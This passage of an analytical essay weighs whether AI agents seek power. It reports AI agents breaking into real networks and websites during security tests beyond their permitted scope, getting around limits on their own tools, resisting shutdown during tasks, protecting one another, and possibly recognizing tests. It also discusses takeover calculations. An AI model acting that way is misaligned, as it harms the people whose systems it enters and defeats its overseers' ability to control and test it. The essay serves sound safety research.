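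That search can't give a useful rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no reason to break into anything. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to giving one. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

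The models in the four earlier cases might have believed what they had read about being in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway, so a misunderstanding can't fully explain its behaviour. However, this is a single transcript, and the model's earlier work may have committed it to a course of action.

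Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent running on OpenAI models pursued a security benchmark so hard that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told him that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked, rather than gone rogue.

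Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

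An agent that works around a restriction to finish a task is acting instrumentally, but this fits the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts only if the agent gains something useful for a wide range of goals, like the things on Bostrom's list. A way past one website's fee helps with very little except getting that website's data.

Access to other people's computers is closer to the predicted pattern, since computers are useful for almost anything. But Anthropic found that in the four break-ins Claude never pursued anything beyond solving its exercise, never tried to coordinate with other agents and never hid the evidence. In some cases it tried to stop. An agent that wanted lasting power would have had reasons to pursue other goals, coordinate with other agents and hide the evidence.

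These incidents therefore support a modest form of Goal Pursuit, in which agents sometimes take harmful actions because those actions help with the task. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat behaved in much the same way.

The pattern could also change without any improvement in planning. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model might develop a desire for power from the characters it has learned to play or from reinforcement learning. The model might also be very good at tasks like hacking but poor at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. Such a model might carry out dangerous steps of a takeover that had no chance of succeeding. The rational-choice account does not predict this, because an agent that was sure to fail would lose more than it gained by trying to seize power.

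### Whether the concept predicts anything

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (October 2026) argues more broadly that writers have defined the concept so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world, and that the definition may be impossible to repair. Arepo thinks that even on the most favourable reading, its predictions are much worse than those of a good general model of AI behaviour should be. Arepo also places it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, few of which have come true. AI safety communities still rely on it heavily, including in interpreting the Hugging Face hack, and Arepo would replace it with something more closely tied to observation.

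The shutdown tests show why the complaint has some merit. If a model resists, a defender can say that it saw the value of staying on, and if it complies after a clearer instruction, that it saw the same value but cared more about obeying. Because the claim fits both results, neither supports it.

Some versions of instrumental convergence make predictions that tests could contradict. If an agent avoids shutdown only because shutdown would interrupt its task, it should comply once the task is over, and all three models that Google DeepMind tested did. An agent with a survival drive should still have resisted. Carlsmith's conditions also imply that power-seeking is less likely if an agent has any of three things: a short deadline, a low chance of success or a strong dislike of the means. Researchers can vary all three.

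The critic in the argument over Google DeepMind's results thought it would be astonishing if AI systems did not pursue instrumental goals, since they would then perform much worse on almost any long task. He expected instrumental reasoning to become stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks, and suggested measuring its strength rather than whether an instruction can override it. His prediction can be tested, but the decline that Alparslan and colleagues saw doesn't settle it, because extra power was of little use in the tasks their model was learning.

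Arepo's appeal to the poor record of earlier predictions is less persuasive, because the record depends on which predictions one groups together. A more serious problem is that the prediction "Agents will tend to seek power" is vague. It specifies no rate, time or exceptions, so almost any result is compatible with it. A forecaster would do better to ask what a particular agent stands to gain, for how long, and what it would have to give up.

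### Experiments that could separate the accounts

A better test would vary three features at once. Suppose an agent has to write a report and finds some spare computers that it has no permission to use. In half the runs, the computers would speed up the work, and in the other half they would be useless and the agent would know it. Half the prompts would read like a thriller and half like an office memo. In half the prompts, the user would also state clearly that staying off the computers matters more than the report. Combining these choices gives eight versions of the test.

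An agent reasoning from its task would take the computers only when they were useful, while one that had learned in training to prefer having resources would take them regardless. An agent following a story would take them more often in the thriller, and one that had misunderstood its user would leave them alone once the user had ranked the two instructions. Researchers could then repeat the test with much longer tasks and with versions of the model trained on different texts and rewards.

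| Account | What it predicts | What researchers have found | Experiment that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Agents resist shutdown when staying on serves their goal, and stop when it doesn't | Resistance during a task and full compliance afterwards, in three models | Vary how much staying on helps, without changing the wording |
| Counting options | Agents favour actions that leave more futures open | Some agents kept exploring when they had plenty, while others settled down | Offer options that differ in number but not in usefulness for the task |
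| Hard tasks | Harder tasks lead agents to more dangerous means | Break-ins during security exercises, with no comparison to easier ones | Make the task steadily harder while keeping a safe method available |
| Training by reward | Agents seek power even where it is useless, if it often earned reward | Little sign of a lasting drive, but no tests after long training that rewarded gathering resources | Reward resource-gathering in one copy of a model but not another, then offer both useless resources |
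| Training by imitation | Behaviour follows the characters and scenes a model has read about | Game wording changed some attack rates, and models protected one another | Compare story-like and plain prompts in models that have read different texts |
| Missing social drives | Agents break rules when nobody will find out | Agents broke rules, but in four break-ins did not hide the evidence | Vary whether anyone is watching and whether they would disapprove |
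| Missing felt experience | Agents without feelings sacrifice others readily | One Claude model shared scarce energy in most trials, while GPT-4o usually attacked | Compare otherwise identical agents with and without simulated bodily needs |
| Misread instructions | Clear priorities end the behaviour | They did so in the maths test, but models in the blackmail tests often disobeyed explicit instructions | Check that the agent understands the rule before giving it a reason to break it |

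## Whether human-like motives restrain power-seeking

If AI agents seek power because they lack human drives or feelings, people who lack some of those feelings should seek power more than people who have them. The closest evidence comes from research on psychopathy, from ordinary people who gain power, and from firms, which have no feelings of their own even though people run them.

### People who lack some of the usual feelings

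Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes low empathy, lack of guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually assess it in prisoners with a 20-item checklist, while many studies of the general public use questionnaires.

Even the claim that psychopathic people have low empathy is disputed. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a 2025 review of 66 studies that used the checklist, covering 5,711 people. Of their 1,672 results, 89% were not statistically significant, and the reviewers found little evidence that psychopathic people have less capacity for empathy. But counting non-significant results doesn't measure the size of an effect. The studies averaged about 87 participants, and a study that size would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about 85% of the time. The review is therefore better evidence against a large deficit than against a small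 one.

Other research does find a deficit in empathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds* pooled 11 studies and found a correlation of about −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy (sharing other people's feelings). If both traits follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people, the one with the higher psychopathy score would have less affective empathy about 61% of the time. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, men with high psychopathy scores reported less concern for others and were less inclined to take their perspectives. After the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two measures, only the difference in concern remained.

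The evidence of abnormal moral judgement is weaker. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. By the same calculation, the more psychopathic of two people would give the more unusual answers only about 54% of the time. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which was not statistically significant. One team found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that the offenders knew right from wrong but didn't care. Studies of French students and American adults also found no link between psychopathy and answers to moral dilemmas.

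These dilemmas are also an imperfect test. Someone who gives the unusual answer, to push a man off a bridge to save five others, might simply care a great deal about saving lives. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a method that separately measures sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms. Studies using it have consistently found that more psychopathic people are less sensitive to norms. Some have also found them less sensitive to consequences, but others have not. Their willingness to push the man therefore probably doesn't come from a stronger wish to save the other five.

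Psychopathy has a clearer connection with exploiting people. For *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (2021), Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues had 176 inmates of two Greek prisons play games for money. In one, a player could keep €10 and leave a partner with €10, or trust the partner with €40. The partner could then split the €40 equally or keep €35. In another, an inmate played an official choosing between two firms. Each firm divided ten points between the quality of a public project and a bribe. Choosing a firm that offered five points of each over one that offered only quality raised the official's payoff from 15 to 17.5 and lowered the losing firm's from 15 to 12.5.

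Inmates with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to split the pot, more likely to choose the larger bribe, and less cooperative in a third game. They filled in the psychopathy questionnaire after playing, so their own selfish choices may have influenced their answers. But the result fits an earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, in which psychopathy was one of the personality traits most strongly associated with less prosocial behaviour.

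Exploiting a partner in a game is very different from seeking power over many people, and the nearest evidence on the latter is about leadership. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they add that leaders with these tendencies were slightly less effective and were strongly disliked by their employees.

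In people with psychopathy, lower concern for others seems to weaken restraint, as Byrnes would predict, but it doesn't turn most of them into determined seekers of power. They are a poor test of what a machine without such concern would do, because psychopathy also brings impulsiveness, which makes long plans harder to carry out, while the AI systems that Byrnes worries about would be patient.

### Railton's argument from psychopathy

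The philosopher Peter Railton draws a more hopeful conclusion from psychopathy. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to notice what matters ethically and respond appropriately. According to Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Railton uses evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that people develop this capacity together with the capacity to respond to evidence. If the two depend on each other, a highly intelligent AI system might be ethically sensitive by default, and developers might be unable to remove that sensitivity without damaging the system's ability to solve problems.

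Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and still have no reason to act on them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation against it. Dung answers that even if they are right, the paperclip maker could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Its statement just wouldn't be a sincere moral judgement.

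Research on psychopathy mostly favours Dung, because people who score highly on measures of psychopathy differ more clearly in how they treat others than in how they judge moral questions. But Railton's definition includes responding to ethical concerns as well as noticing them, so he has not simply confused understanding with motivation. He could be right that the two usually develop together in people, but a machine might acquire the understanding without the motivation, because its training could reward good reasoning without rewarding concern for anyone. Dung points out that reinforcement learning can make a system very good at pursuing almost any reward, including a video game score, but it is an open question whether this is also true of abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

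### Ordinary people with great power

People with ordinary feelings can also lose restraint when they gain power. King Leopold II of Belgium had to share power at home with an elected parliament, which extended the vote and limited child labour during his reign. He also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced people to gather rubber by taking hostages and killing those who resisted. Historians often put the death toll in the millions. The same man ruled both countries, so a difference in capacity for feeling can't explain the contrast. He may have cared much less about Africans than about Belgians, but human sympathy is often selective.

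People who want power are more likely to get it, so the behaviour of rulers can't show what power does to everyone else. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had participants act as leaders who divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or with more ways to divide the money, were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them over time. The sums were small, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave with a country at stake.

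Power might change what people want, or it might remove their reasons for holding back. The second possibility matters more for AI, because an agent's behaviour could change even if its motives stayed the same. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith compares this to the saying that power corrupts, since an AI system has more incentive to try to seize power when it has a better chance of succeeding. Approval Reward could also stop working as a restraint, since a ruler can choose to be surrounded by admirers.

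Some people give up power. George Washington left the US presidency in 1797 after two terms, though no law required him to. Human motives can therefore restrain a powerful person, but not reliably.

### Firms

Human feelings did not stop the people who ran the East India Company from seeking power for it. The company began in 1600 as a trading venture whose investors wanted profits. It raised troops to protect its trade, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and used the revenue to pay for more troops and goods. By 1803 it had an army of around 200,000 men. It had acquired territory, soldiers and tax revenue because they helped it make money.

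Unusually callous bosses could explain some cases like this, but Landay and colleagues found only a weak link between psychopathy and leadership, so callousness isn't a good general explanation. Firms can also do harm because they divide up the work. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Most of the company's employees had nothing to do with the deception. Someone who would never poison a neighbour may find it easier to approve software that makes the air slightly worse for millions of strangers.

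The cars' software resembled Byrnes's robot, which obeys only while its trainer is watching. The consciences of the people involved had not stopped the deception, which outside researchers discovered by testing the cars on ordinary roads.

Firms are only a partial model for AI agents. A firm needs workers, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. It also has competitors, and a government can take away its powers, as Britain did in 1858 when it ended the East India Company's rule over India. Most firms never try to seize territory, largely because they would fail and have easier ways to make money. Firms show that a system with human-like parts is not necessarily restrained, and that an organization without feelings can be safe enough if others can stop it.

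### Whether safe AI has to be like us

Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe because they think training will leave a superintelligence with a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange, but denies that catastrophe follows. He calls a motive "human-like" if it is built on human concepts, even if people don't have that motive. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a human-like motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. He accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a future with almost no value. But he thinks that even a system with perfect long-term goals would take over the world if it could, because it would use the power to do good. Making an AI system's goals more like ours would therefore not remove its reason to seek power.

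He would instead have developers build systems that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing power or resisting correction. Such a system would judge an action by its kind as well as its results. For example, an honest agent of this kind would refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing meant telling five later. An agent that wanted to minimize its total number of lies would tell the first one.

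Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can be somewhat strange and still be safe. He imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second system is dangerous only if one of those cases comes up and it responds by seeking power. Similarly, an image classifier may mistake a doctored photograph of a gorilla for a school bus and still recognize nearly all ordinary photographs. Searching for the most cat-like image tests the classifier's concept of a cat more severely than recognizing cats in photographs does, because the search favors images that exploit any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith wants an AI system to use its principles to rule out bad actions, as the classifier rules out pictures without cats, rather than search for the most honest action.

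Whether an AI system is like us is a separate question from whether it will seek power. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to taking over successfully, −20 to trying and failing, and 0 to leaving things as they are. Trying also loses it 4 whether or not it succeeds, because it dislikes what it would have to do. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) − 4, so the agent will try only if p is above 80%. If it values success at 100 instead, it will try whenever p is above 20%. These thresholds are the same for a human and a machine. Human feelings matter if they change the numbers, for instance by making the agent dislike the means more, but motives unlike ours could change them in the same way.

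Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this calculation and say that p would be close to 1 for a superintelligence. The agent in the example would then take over even if it valued success at only 5. They also expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations very unlike its training, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to increase a system's abilities only while it has no way to seize power, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. His plan is most plausible for systems that are useful but not yet able to defeat everyone, and he hopes such systems can help people find safer ways to build their successors. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange drives of a system smarter than people.

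A commenter on the essay doubted, for reasons close to Byrnes's, that such principles would become deeply rooted in an AI system that developers reward mostly for results. The system might then look for ways around them, a risk Carlsmith acknowledges. Carlsmith also thinks absolute rules would work badly, because a system might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of breaking one. But a large enough gain can outweigh a rule that has limited weight.

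### How far the human evidence carries over

Human restraint depends partly on people being different from one another. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each has an even chance of refusing, whatever the others decide. The chance that all ten join is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of one AI system replace the officers and all make the same choice, the chance is 1 in 2. Copies with different instructions or information might choose differently, but they would be much less independent than ten people with separate lives. The evidence from firms may make AI look safer than it is, because a company of copies might have nobody inclined to refuse or to warn outsiders.

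An AI agent's speed would weaken outside checks on its power. An agent that worked 100 times as fast as a person could do ten years of work in about five weeks, while courts, elections and journalists would still work at human speed. Leopold II of Belgium kept the Congo for 23 years before an international campaign forced him to give it up, and a much faster ruler could have done far more in that time.

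Human rulers depend on people who could turn against them, and they grow old and die. An AI agent with few equals might depend on nobody and be able to gain near-absolute power. No human has been in this position, so we can't learn from human history how well any motive, human-like or not, would restrain such an agent.

In other ways, AI may be easier to restrain than people. Nobody could test how Leopold II would rule the Congo before giving him control of it, but developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated situations before deciding whether to release it. Every copy of a system that passes starts with whatever made it pass, whether that is good motives or the ability to recognize a test, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests.
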